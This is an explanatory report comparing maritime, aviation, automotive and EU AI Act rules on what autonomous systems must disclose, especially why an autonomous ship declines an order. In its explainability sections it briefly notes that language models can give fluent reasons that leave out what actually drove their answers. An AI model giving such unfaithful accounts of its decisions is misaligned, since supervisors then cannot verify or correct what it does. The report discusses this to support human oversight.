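MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives the timetable for a mandatory version of the Code. Drafting is due to begin in 2028, adoption should follow by 1 July 2030, and the binding code would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before that, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase, governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice.

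These dates may slip. According to IMO's account of the May session, several delegations considered them unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it as the goal. It also ran out of time to plan the experience-building phase, so the committee left that to its next session, which will meet in December 2026. That session's tasks include a reporting template, which will determine what governments collect and therefore what the drafters of the binding code know about ships' messages, refusals and failures.

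### Information for operators

The operator should receive some of the most useful information before the ship sails. Under the Code, each ship's safety certificate comes with a record of its operational envelope, including limits on weather, place and traffic. The record also lists each fallback state, the conditions that trigger it and what the ship then does. The remote operations centre should have a copy, so a supervisor could look up whether the ship stops its engines after losing contact.

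Under the Code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is working within its own design limits, which favours limits that software can measure. For example, IMO's model for describing these limits includes a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

During the voyage, the ship should notify the crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it remains in one (paragraph 8.4.5). That paragraph does not require the notice to give a reason, but the chapter on alerts partly addresses this. Its examples of events that need an alert include entering a fallback state, losing backup equipment and a critical system leaving its design limits. An audible alert should direct the operator to a display that shows at least the alert's cause "upon request" (13.3).

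Those two words are a weakness because, as the drone experiments showed, people often don't make the request. An operator whose ship has just stopped has a stronger reason to look, but may also be handling alerts from five other ships. Under the same paragraph, alerts should also contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. If the right action depends on the cause, a display that hides the cause behind a button arguably fails this requirement.

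Other provisions on alerts address problems that accident investigators found. Alerts should go to the station of the person responsible for the task, unlike the chirps in the *Royal Majesty*'s chart room. The master should also receive them at all times. Each situation should trigger only one alert if practicable, which might spare operators competing warnings like those the 737 MAX crews faced.

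Under paragraph 8.7, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should also have ample time and enough information to take over, and always be prepared to do so without risk to the task. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, similarly describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore.

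Taken literally, paragraph 8.7 is hard to reconcile with the proposal that one person supervise six ships. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per person. The flag state approves staffing ship by ship, and may need to review its approval if a centre approved for one ship adds a second. A supervisor with too many ships could still cite paragraph 8.7, because information that arrives while they are busy with another ship does not give them ample time.

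Under paragraph 10.7, the information should be accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous, with indicators of task status that let the operator verify the system's behaviour at any time. An operator could cite the word "accurate" when asking for faithful explanations, because a reason that did not produce the manoeuvre, however fluently stated, is inaccurate information about the system. But the Code does not prescribe a test of faithfulness.

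### Information for authorities

Flag states should receive much more information than operators do. The Code divides approval into five stages: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant, which could be the owner, shipyard or maker, submits a description of how the ship will operate, a risk assessment, a summary of which tasks are done by people and which by machines, and a list of departures from existing rules. It also submits a test plan, which should cover faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. Simulations may supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them.

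The operator has no general right under the Code to see this file. Operational conditions should reach the "relevant parties", and manuals should be accessible to authorised staff, but the risk assessment and test reports may stay with the applicant and the flag state. If the maker handles the application, the shipping company should ask for copies in its contract. Remote operators should also take part in realistic test scenarios before certification. These sessions would be a good time to test how the company's supervisors respond to wrong proposals.

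The Code is less clear about what happens when the maker retrains a neural network. It provides for another survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained camera network might be compatible, secure and stable but worse at recognising kayaks. The description of how the ship operates should be re-evaluated after any software change, but the flag state may decide how much of the risk assessment to repeat. An operator can remove this doubt by requiring the maker to report every retraining, with test results from before and after.

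The Code is more specific about logs. Ships should keep electronic data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of operations, including automated decisions where applicable (9.10). Flag states and accident investigators should receive the data on request. If drafters include this in the binding code, it will be one of the easiest provisions to enforce, because an inspector can ask for the log from three weeks ago.

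Thirty days is enough after an obvious accident if someone saves the data at once, but it is too short for many other purposes. Cargo owners usually have a year to sue under the Hague-Visby Rules. A search for near misses needs data from a long run of uneventful voyages, and 30 days is only about 8 per cent of a year. If the maker holds the data, the paragraph also gives no right of access to insurers, injured people or even the operator.

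Storage costs don't justify keeping a planner's decisions only that long. The planner in the declined-waypoint example calculated 350 costs every five seconds, or about 6 million a day. At four bytes each, they take up 24 megabytes a day and less than 9 gigabytes a year. Camera footage takes up far more space, so a company might keep a year of decisions but only the footage around alerts, refusals and manual takeovers.

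### Navigation and remote control

The provisions above on safety management, software and alerts are in Part II of the Code, which applies to every ship under it. Part III covers particular functions and is structured in more detail. Each chapter starts with a goal, breaks it down into functional requirements, and in many cases adds "expected performances" that show how a ship can meet them.

For navigation, the system should be able to confirm to the master that it has correctly received a voyage plan and can carry it out. It should not use or modify a plan without the master's approval. It should warn the master when conditions require the ship to depart from the plan, and it should provide access to its information and "all analysis" as necessary. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls, so that a frozen navigation program cannot block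 it.

The chapter on remote operations lists what an operator should know: the state of the communication link, which systems they can control, which location has control, and whether the ship has left its operational envelope. Only one location should have control at a time. Knowing which one has it would resolve one ambiguity of an unexplained "Unable", since a supervisor would already know if their console did not have command.

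When its link weakens, the ship should send data in an order of priority that its designers set in advance. This ranking is a disclosure decision because it affects what the supervisor receives. If refusals rank below routine engine data, the supervisor may lose them when the connection is poor. An operator therefore has good grounds to ask that reason codes rank near the top.

Under the Code, software that monitors stability should be able to suggest a remedy when the ship no longer meets the stability criteria, and a different speed or course in dangerous waves. The navigation chapter does not call for software to suggest an alternative when it rejects a route, although this would be just as useful.

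Other people receive less information. Someone rescued from the water should have instructions and a way to contact the remote operations centre, and outside firefighters should receive relevant data. The centre should also be able to communicate with third parties, but the Code adds no separate duty to tell a nearby ship what the software plans to do next. The autonomous ship must follow the COLREGs, but if the nearby ship's master needs to know more, they may have to call the centre and ask.

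### Can a learned system be explainable?

Paragraph 10.4 is the broadest disclosure provision. In it, IMO wants software to be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and "for all decision-making processes". This should give "relevant personnel" an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documents. The Code defines 44 terms, but not "transparent", "explainable", "relevant" or "appropriate".

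Read strictly, the paragraph requires a ship to be able to output the reason for every decision its software makes. A planner that adds up explicit penalties could do this, but a neural network that classifies camera images could not. Many autonomous ships rely on such networks, so strict enforcement would keep them in port. Flag states would probably ignore the paragraph rather than enforce it.

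The text can also be read more practically, as requiring the maker to explain each decision-making process, such as detecting vessels or choosing a route, rather than each individual decision. The references to development, data sources and documentation fit this reading, because a maker can disclose these for any neural network. The Code's stated aims of staying neutral between technologies and avoiding unintended barriers to new ones fit it too.

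On this reading, a learned system can meet paragraph 10.4, but only if its maker opens its development records to the people who need them. Trade secrecy is then a bigger obstacle than the neural network. The Code does not expressly override trade secrecy, but a flag state can ask for more documents and withhold approval until it gets them.

There is also a risk of reading the paragraph too loosely. A maker could hand over a thousand pages about its training data, and the supervisor would still not know why the ship had turned. That would be hard to square with paragraph 8.7, under which operators should be able to interpret outputs and verify decisions. A sensible compromise would be for the maker to describe four things for each process:

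- what information it uses
- what it produces
- how often it is wrong, and in which conditions
- what reason, if any, the ship can truthfully give at the time

For a camera network, the last entry might be "none, but the display shows the image". This is more useful than an invented explanation, and the operator then knows to look for an independent check.

### What counts as appropriate understanding, and who decides

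What each person needs to understand about the ship depends on their job. A supervisor needs to predict what the ship will do and recognise when its information is unreliable. A technician needs to find and isolate faults, and a surveyor needs to connect each safety claim with a test. Under the Code's training provisions, remote operators should understand the ship's systems well enough to operate them safely, which supports this approach.

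A flag state could test that understanding directly. Suppose 20 supervisors each predict what the ship will do in ten simulated situations, three of which involve a failed sensor. If they get 190 of the 200 answers right, they score 95 per cent. But if all ten mistakes involve failed sensors, they got only 50 of those 60 answers right, or 83 per cent. The overall score would hide gaps in understanding in the situations where supervisors need it most.

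The flag state, or an organisation it authorises, decides whether a ship complies, and the flag state agrees the evaluation criteria with the applicant. Two flag states could therefore reach different conclusions about identical ships. Under the Code, a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state should be fully satisfied before issuing another. This offers some protection against owners who switch to a more lenient country, but it doesn't stop an owner from choosing a lenient flag at the start.

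Some flag states may also lack the expertise to judge. At the May session, IMO noted concerns that many developing countries have limited technical and regulatory capacity to oversee autonomous ships. A government without machine learning specialists will depend heavily on the applicant's account or on an outside inspector.

Other companies cannot easily check how a ship satisfied paragraph 10.4, because the model certificate and record have entries for limits, fallback states and departures from existing rules, but none for this. A charterer comparing two certified ships could not tell that one maker had supplied tested explanations and the other only a manual. Adding an entry to the record for how the ship met the paragraph would fix this.

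### For and against open wording

Goal-based rules state the result that a ship must achieve and leave the method to its designers. They make sense here because a detailed rule on displays written in 2026 might be out of date by the time it became binding in 2032, and because a small survey boat doesn't need the same console as a large cargo ship. The evidence on explanations is also too mixed to justify prescribing one format, and requiring every ship to show more reasoning could increase over-reliance.

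However, open wording is difficult to enforce. A surveyor can fail a ship that keeps its logs for only 20 days, but will struggle to fail one because its information is not "sufficient". Makers who interpret the word generously will spend more than competitors who don't, and an operator learns how its maker interpreted the word only after buying the ship. Vague rules also help less in a dispute, because each side can find an expert to support its interpretation.

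Paragraph 10.4 is weak because it reads like a goal but lacks the functional requirements and expected performances that make goals workable in Part III. Goal-based wording is not really to blame, since IMO describes only Part III as goal-based and calls the provisions in Parts I and II prescriptive. The override provision is easier to verify. "Simple to operate" is open to argument, but a surveyor can check whether the override works when the navigation software has crashed.

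The binding code could keep the broad goal in 10.4 and add a few expected performances. For example, it could require a ship to acknowledge every order, identify the source of every reason it gives, and store the data needed to reproduce a decision. None of these would require a particular type of software or display.

The experience-building phase could show which additions are worth making. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form to IMO, and One Sea, a group that attends IMO meetings as an observer, has proposed standardised data collection. A form that covered only accidents would miss most of the relevant evidence. It should also record the number of refusals, the share that came with a reason, the share that supervisors overrode, and how often a later check of the logs showed that the supervisor was right. Ships that report from 2027 could give drafters a year or more of data by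 the end of 2028.

### A ship that declines an order

The present Code has no paragraph specifically about refused orders, such as the declined waypoint. The ship refuses that order because of shallow water, but it is working normally and has not left its operational envelope. An operator therefore has to work out which of the general provisions apply.

| Provision | What the ship should provide | Effect on the declined order |
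|---|---|---|
| 8.4.5 | Notice of a fallback state | None, because the ship is still inside its envelope |
| 13.4.1 | Alerts for events such as equipment failures | None of the listed examples fits, because nothing has failed |
| 16.4.1 | Confirmation that it received a voyage plan and can carry it out | If the order counts as a new plan, the master can see that confirmation is missing, but not why |
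| 16.4.2 | A way to access its information and analysis "as necessary" | The depth calculation should be available to someone who looks for it |
| 16.4.4 | A warning when conditions require a departure from the voyage plan | None, because the ship is keeping to its plan |
| 10.7 | Sufficient and unambiguous information, with feedback "where necessary" | Silence probably falls short, and "Unable" arguably does too |
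| 16.5 | An override that works immediately | The supervisor can take control without learning the reason |

No paragraph expressly requires the ship to give a reason. The operator's best argument rests on paragraph 10.7. "Unable" is ambiguous, and a supervisor who cannot choose the next step lacks sufficient information. The maker could reply that the supervisor can override the ship and that further feedback was not "necessary". The operator has the better case, because a supervisor who overrides the ship without knowing the reason could run it aground, but a flag state could reasonably accept either view.

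The supervisor would learn more if the ship had declined the order because its depth sensor had failed. The ship as a whole might still be inside its envelope, which the Code calls a degraded state. But if the sensor is critical, its failure should trigger an alert, and the supervisor could request the cause. The Code therefore covers equipment failures more fully than it covers decisions the operator did not expect from software that works as designed.

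A company can close this gap with one clause in its purchase contract:

*When the system does not carry out an order, it shall notify the person who gave the order within five seconds. The notice shall state the rule or limit that prevented the action, the measured value and its source, or that no reason is available.*

The last few words allow a learned component to report what it cannot explain. The five-second limit is an example, and the actual limit should depend on how quickly the ship and its link can normally respond. A surveyor could test the clause by sending 50 orders that the ship should decline for known causes, then comparing the replies with those causes. If all 50 replies were correct and on time, the true failure rate for such orders would probably be below 6 per cent, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. A company that needs more certainty can send 300 orders.

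### Classification societies and national rules

Classification societies inspect ships and write technical rules for them. Flag states often authorise these societies to issue certificates, and the MASS Code allows the same for autonomous ships. The societies are therefore likely to turn many of the Code's general principles into questions that a surveyor can answer.

DNV, a classification society based in Norway, introduced class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2025. A notation records which set of rules a ship meets. DNV's notations cover navigation, engineering, other operations and safety separately, and distinguish decision support, remote control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. ABS, the American society where Kei is a vice president, has separate notations for autonomous and remotely controlled functions. Using these labels is more precise than calling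 a whole ship "autonomous". If a maker claims supervised autonomy for navigation, a surveyor can ask who supervises it, from where and with what information.

The societies also have common requirements for computer systems on ships, called UR E22, which IMO cites in the Code's chapter on software. UR E22 divides systems into three categories by how dangerous a failure would be, and requires more documents and testing where the danger is greater. An operator can ask which category each system belongs to and request the matching test reports. These reports are good evidence of whether software works and how its maker controls changes, but they would not show that a reason displayed on the supervisor's screen is true.

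National rules can go further than the MASS Code by being binding. In the United Kingdom, the third edition of the Workboat Code has applied since December 2023 and has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. The Workboat Code covers boats less than 24 metres long, many of which are too small for the main scope of the MASS Code. A British operator of a small survey boat may therefore have firmer legal duties than the owner of a large autonomous cargo ship whose flag state has not adopted the MASS Code.

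Coastal states may add their own conditions. In the May discussions, one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into waters under its jurisdiction, and called for the Code to stress liability, possibly including strict liability for more autonomous ships. Delegates had also been unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for trials. Under the adopted text, the flag state issues them and should limit each one to a stated period and area. A certificate from one country does not determine what another will require the operator to disclose, so before a voyage the operator should ask the authorities along the route whether they require notice of autonomous operation, a contact at the remote operations centre or access to the ship's logs.

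## General standards and laws on disclosure by autonomous systems

The MASS Code contains no test of whether a ship's software is explainable. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard published by the international engineering association IEEE, comes closer to providing one. According to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), it covers all autonomous systems, from vehicles and care robots to software that recommends a diagnosis. The standard is voluntary, but a shipping company can write its requirements into a purchase contract.

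Binding law is of limited help to ship operators. The EU AI Act contains detailed disclosure duties, but it leaves most ships, cars and aircraft to the laws that already govern them.

### Levels of transparency for five groups

IEEE 7001 divides the people who need information into five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5. The table is based on Winfield and colleagues' summary of the draft standard's levels for robots. A contract should cite the published standard instead.

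| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also records high-level decisions |
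| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets the first three. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker could supply a "why" function without a manual. An operator should therefore list every user level it wants, such as "1 and 3".

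For the public, level 1 follows the computer scientist Toby Walsh's proposed rule that people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and that the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. If a skipper radios an autonomous ship and software answers, it would have to identify itself as software. Level 2 adds information about the data the system collects on people nearby.

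The working group drafted level 1 to match what well-designed systems already offered, and deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Makers can now use a language model to produce fluent answers to such questions, but the experiments with hints showed that the reasons a model gives may leave out what changed its answer.

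An assessor applying the standard checks only whether each feature is demonstrably present. The draft's definition of transparency excludes false information, so an operator can argue that a "why" function with invented answers doesn't count. But none of the levels includes a test that would expose invented answers, so the operator has to ask for one separately.

### Specifying what is needed, assessing what is there

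Before or during design, a company can write a System Transparency Specification to set the levels a system needs. For an existing system, it can carry out a System Transparency Assessment to check which levels the system meets and list the evidence. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing levels based on an ethical risk assessment, which looks for harms such as deception and over-trust as well as physical injury. The British standard BS 8611 describes how to do one.

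They illustrate both processes with fictional products. The specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner gives reasons for leaving some levels out. For example, the cleaner needs no "why" function because it has only a few behaviours, which it signals with lights and sounds. The assessment of a talking teddy bear gives it level 2 for investigators, assuming that its maker has added the data recorder that a risk assessment recommended.

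Writing down the reasons for omissions is useful for ships too. If a maker doesn't plan to log the reasons for a ship's decisions, the buyer can ask the maker to justify this omission while the design can still be changed.

### An invented delivery vessel

A company runs a small electric vessel that carries groceries to several islands, with one supervisor on shore. The company first specifies the levels it needs, then assesses the vessel.

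| Group | Specified | Found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors (users) | 1 and 3 | 1 | A way to ask why the vessel did something |
| People nearby (general public) | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Accident investigators | 4 | 2 | Decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

At 18:02 the supervisor orders the vessel into a harbour, but it waits outside for 40 minutes. The log records the order and the sensor readings, and shows that the engine was idling. The company can't tell from the log whether the planner rejected the order, the camera network detected an obstacle or the program crashed. Nobody is hurt, so no official investigator will look into the incident.

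Reaching level 4 may be fairly easy. Waiting outside the harbour is a high-level decision, and the software can record "obstacle detected in the entrance" as the reason. The maker does not have to explain how the neural network recognised the obstacle. The supervisors' "why" function could display the same entry, but the contract should state that the function covers orders the vessel did not carry out. The draft describes a function that explains the robot's previous action, and a maker could argue that staying put is not an action.

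Even without these changes, the maker could call the vessel compliant. According to Winfield and colleagues, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a user manual alone might be enough. They warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and say that a proper description gives the result for every group. An average would also mislead, because the vessel's good results for certifiers don't help its supervisor.

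### Revisions and evidence of use

IEEE (2022) approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It is still active and free to read, and IEEE listed no revision project as of December 2025. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision, so this one should come up for review by the end of 2031. A related standard, P2976, is meant to classify explainable AI systems and set requirements for them. It was still in development in October 2025, when an IEEE committee recommended approving changes to the project (IEEE (2025)).

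There is little public evidence that makers use IEEE 7001. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as a way to measure or specify transparency. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* links the standard to CertifAIEd, a certification programme that covers transparency, bias and privacy, but names no product assessed against the standard. Companies may be using it privately in contracts. Until some of them publish results, an operator cannot know how consistently two assessors would grade the same ship.

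Winfield and colleagues hoped that others would write versions of the standard for particular industries. A maritime version could define a "why" function for refused orders and set a time limit for the answer, both of which are hard to do in a standard that covers chatbots as well as cars.

### The EU AI Act's duties for makers and operators

The EU AI Act calls the maker of a system the provider and a company that uses it the deployer. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some products need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and a system can be high-risk because it is such a product or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

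Article 13 covers what the maker tells the operator. The system must be transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose and its tested accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks
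- the measures that allow people to oversee the system
- how to collect, store and interpret its logs

Under this article, a company buying a high-risk camera system could insist on being told that it often misses small boats at dusk. The article requires less disclosure about the reasons for a system's outputs. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, identifies the items that concern explaining outputs. These include a description of the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker whose system cannot explain its outputs may be able to comply by saying so.

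Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice abnormal behaviour, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. The design must also let these people remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. That aim is sensible, but in the drone experiments, more disclosure made people more inclined to agree with the software. A maker could meet this requirement with a warning in the manual that changes nobody's behaviour. It would be better for the maker to show how many wrong proposals supervisors rejected in a trial.

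*Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, as reproduced by Springlex, sets out the operator's own duties. The operator must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and tell the maker and the authorities about serious incidents. It must also generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is about six times as long as the 30 days in the MASS Code but still too short for most cargo claims.

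Articles 13 and 26 also divide responsibility between the maker and the operator. Once the maker sets a limit in the instructions, an operator that ignores it breaches its own duty. An operator should therefore read the instructions before signing the contract and object to any limits too restrictive for a real voyage to meet.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions about people that an operator bases on the output of an Annex III system. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

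### How far the Act reaches ships, cars and aircraft

Whether Article 13 applies to a product in Annex I depends on which of the annex's two sections lists it. The Act's requirements apply fully to products in Section A, which include lifts, toys and medical devices. Section B covers marine equipment, motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B, and Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86 are not among them. The provisions that do apply include the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing and the articles that amend the product laws.

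The EU plans to add requirements to the laws on these products "in due course". The requirements would be like those in Articles 8 to 15, which include transparency and human oversight. Until then, the Act gives a car buyer or an airline no direct right to the instructions that Article 13 describes.

The gap may be wider for ships, because the EU law in Section B covers listed types of marine equipment, not whole ships. A collision-avoidance program that is not on the equipment list might fall outside Annex I, and Annex III does not list ship navigation. If an autonomous ship struck a fisherman's boat, the fisherman could not rely on Article 86, because it covers only Annex III systems and excludes those used in critical infrastructure.

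A shipping company that uses AI to select job applicants for its remote operations centre will have a legal right to clear instructions from the maker of the recruitment software, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation. The company may have no such right against the maker of the software that steers its ships. The product law for leisure boats is in Section A, so an autonomous yacht could face stricter disclosure rules under the Act than a cargo ship.

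The July amendments also moved machinery, including many industrial robots, from Section A to Section B. The European Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the maker's duties on transparency, oversight, logs and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The duties to be reflected do not include Article 26, so a warehouse that uses a robot may receive the maker's instructions but have no duty under the Act itself to follow them. Workplace safety law may cover some of that gap.

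### Later dates and missing standards

The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the authorities were not ready. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems whose use is listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product law listed in Annex I.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, so the right it grants seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rule that makes a system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

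Older systems are exempt from most of these duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, not only the units already sold. If a maker sells its first autonomous yacht in June 2028 and another 20 of the same design in 2030, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to any of the 21. A new boat bought in 2030 would therefore not necessarily come with the new disclosures, and the buyer would need to ask for them in the contract. Disputes are likely over whether retraining a neural network counts as a significant change in design.

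Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. A maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In the July regulation, the European Union blames delays in preparing these standards for part of the heavier-than-expected burden on companies. It also tells the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with both the Act and the product law that applies to them. Without harmonised standards, a maker must decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means, and the operator has no agreed measure for challenging that decision.

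One amendment could help an operator whose ship contains parts from several makers. If a company becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by changing an existing AI system, the original maker must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. Makers who refuse can be fined. The duty does not apply if the original maker clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a cautious maker may add that statement to every licence. The rule does not directly cover ships' equipment in Section B, but it is a good model for a contract clause. The Navy boats that collided off California carried software from several companies, and such a clause could have required each company to give the others a list of its software's known limitations and failure modes.

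### ISO/IEC documents

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published documents on this subject in 2025. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system. It groups this information into four categories: the system's setting, the system as a whole, its models and its data. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes what different people want from explanations and which methods might provide them. It is a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

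The taxonomy and the specification are both voluntary, and neither sets a minimum standard for systems. The taxonomy is useful mainly as a shared vocabulary. Two makers asked for "model information" might send quite different files, but their answers are easier to compare when the request cites the taxonomy's categories. The specification can help an operator ask why the maker chose an explanation method, but a recognised method can still give false results.

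### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has some of the most detailed guidance on when people should receive an explanation. Its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in the right detail and at the right time.

According to the paper, engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations during development and after operations, when they have time to study data, while pilots and air traffic controllers need them during operations. The paper says the company seeking approval should decide which outputs need an explanation for pilots and controllers, present it clearly, and set the level of detail and the timing to suit the situation. The system should also indicate how reliable its output is.

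Most of the other documents don't cover timing. For a ship, EASA's approach would mean deciding before the voyage that a supervisor has, say, 30 seconds to judge a proposed turn, then designing an explanation they can read and check in that time. A company can test this in a simulator.

The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA left more advanced automation, in which people have little or no part in decisions, for later work. The guidance therefore suits a supervised ship better than one that sails unwatched for 50 minutes of every hour. In November 2025, the agency first proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation.

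The July amendments to the AI Act should give this work more legal weight. When the Commission makes future rules under the EU's aviation law, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements apply to AI used as a safety component, in areas that include equipment, air traffic management and drones. The wording "take account of" lets the Commission adapt them, which is reasonable because a pilot needs different information from a recruiter.

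### Cars that ask for help

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. It took effect in 2021 and binds manufacturers in countries that apply it. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. In most cases it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre.

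A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, which leaves the driver little time to read. A ship at 10 knots travels about 50 metres in the same time, so its supervisor often has time to read a short reason. The supervisor is not necessarily safer, because a ship also needs much longer to turn or stop.

The car must also carry a data storage system that records when the automation is switched on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre. For each takeover prompt, the system records the type of cause, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. This record is similar to the reason code in the declined-waypoint example, and it shows that lawmakers can require a reason without requiring a maker to explain a neural network.

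But the recorded cause is mainly for people who examine the data later. At the time, the driver must receive a clear instruction to take over. "Unplanned event" is also too vague to help a ship's supervisor choose between waiting, slowing down and steering by hand. A maritime version would need more specific categories and have to send them to the supervisor at once.

In January 2026, a working party approved a broader draft UN text on automated driving. It relies more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft also includes monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. Safety cases suit systems that differ too much for one set of detailed rules, but the quality of the disclosure then depends heavily on whoever reviews the argument.

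### The British law on automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. The Act makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an approved vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle needs a person who can take over, that person is generally not liable for how it drives itself. They become responsible again once they take control or the time limit on a transition demand expires.

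Some vehicles will have nobody on board who can take over, so a licensed operator will be responsible for dealing with problems during their journeys, as a remote operations centre is for a ship. The government can impose duties to share information through both the vehicle's authorisation and the operator's licence.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A company that failed to tell the regulator that its car had dragged a pedestrian could face prosecution. This threat gives managers a personal reason to ask their engineers what they know, but it may also encourage lawyers to remove as much information as possible from the company's answers.

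Specially appointed inspectors will investigate incidents involving cars to find out what happened and reduce future risks, without assigning blame, much as investigators already do in shipping and aviation.

### The instruments compared

In this table, "tested" means that an outsider could check compliance against a stated feature, figure or time limit.

| Instrument | Who discloses to whom | When | Can it be tested? | Does it bind? | Is a reason required when the system declines or stops? |
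|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Maker or system to five groups | Before, during and after use | Yes, for the presence of each feature | Only by contract or if a regulator adopts it | Only if the buyer specifies a suitable level |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Maker to operator | Before and during use | Partly; harmonised standards are late | From December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for Section B products | Not expressly |
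| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Operator to maker, authorities and workers | During use and after incidents | Partly; the period for keeping logs is easy to check | As above | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Operator to affected person | After a decision | Weakly | Yes, for most Annex III uses; the starting date is arguable | Only for decisions about people |
| ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254 | Maker to whoever needs the information | Throughout the system's life | No minimum level | No | No |
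| EASA concept paper | Applicant to EASA; system to pilots and controllers | Before approval, during and after use | Partly | No, it is guidance | Where the user needs an explanation |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Car to driver and data recorder; maker to approval authority | Before approval and during use | Yes | Yes, in countries that apply it | The type of cause must be recorded |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Responsible companies to government and inspectors | Before approval, during use and after incidents | Depends on further regulations | Yes, once the relevant parts are in force | Not in the Act itself |
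| MASS Code | Applicant to flag state; ship to crew and remote operators | Before approval and during the voyage | Partly | Not yet | Causes of alerts on request; not expressly for declined orders |

UN Regulation No. 157 has the clearest test and the narrowest scope. It deals with a car in a motorway lane and a driver in the front seat, so it can list the events to record. IEEE 7001 is the only general text in the table with graded levels, but a maker can ignore it unless a customer requires compliance.

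None of these instruments expressly requires a system to tell the person who gave an order why it did not carry it out. They were mostly written for other situations, such as a car that gives control back to its driver or a program that scores an applicant. A ship operator who wants such a rule still has to put it in the contract, but can borrow cause categories from the UN regulation, timing from EASA and a log of reasons from IEEE 7001.

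### Paperwork without understanding

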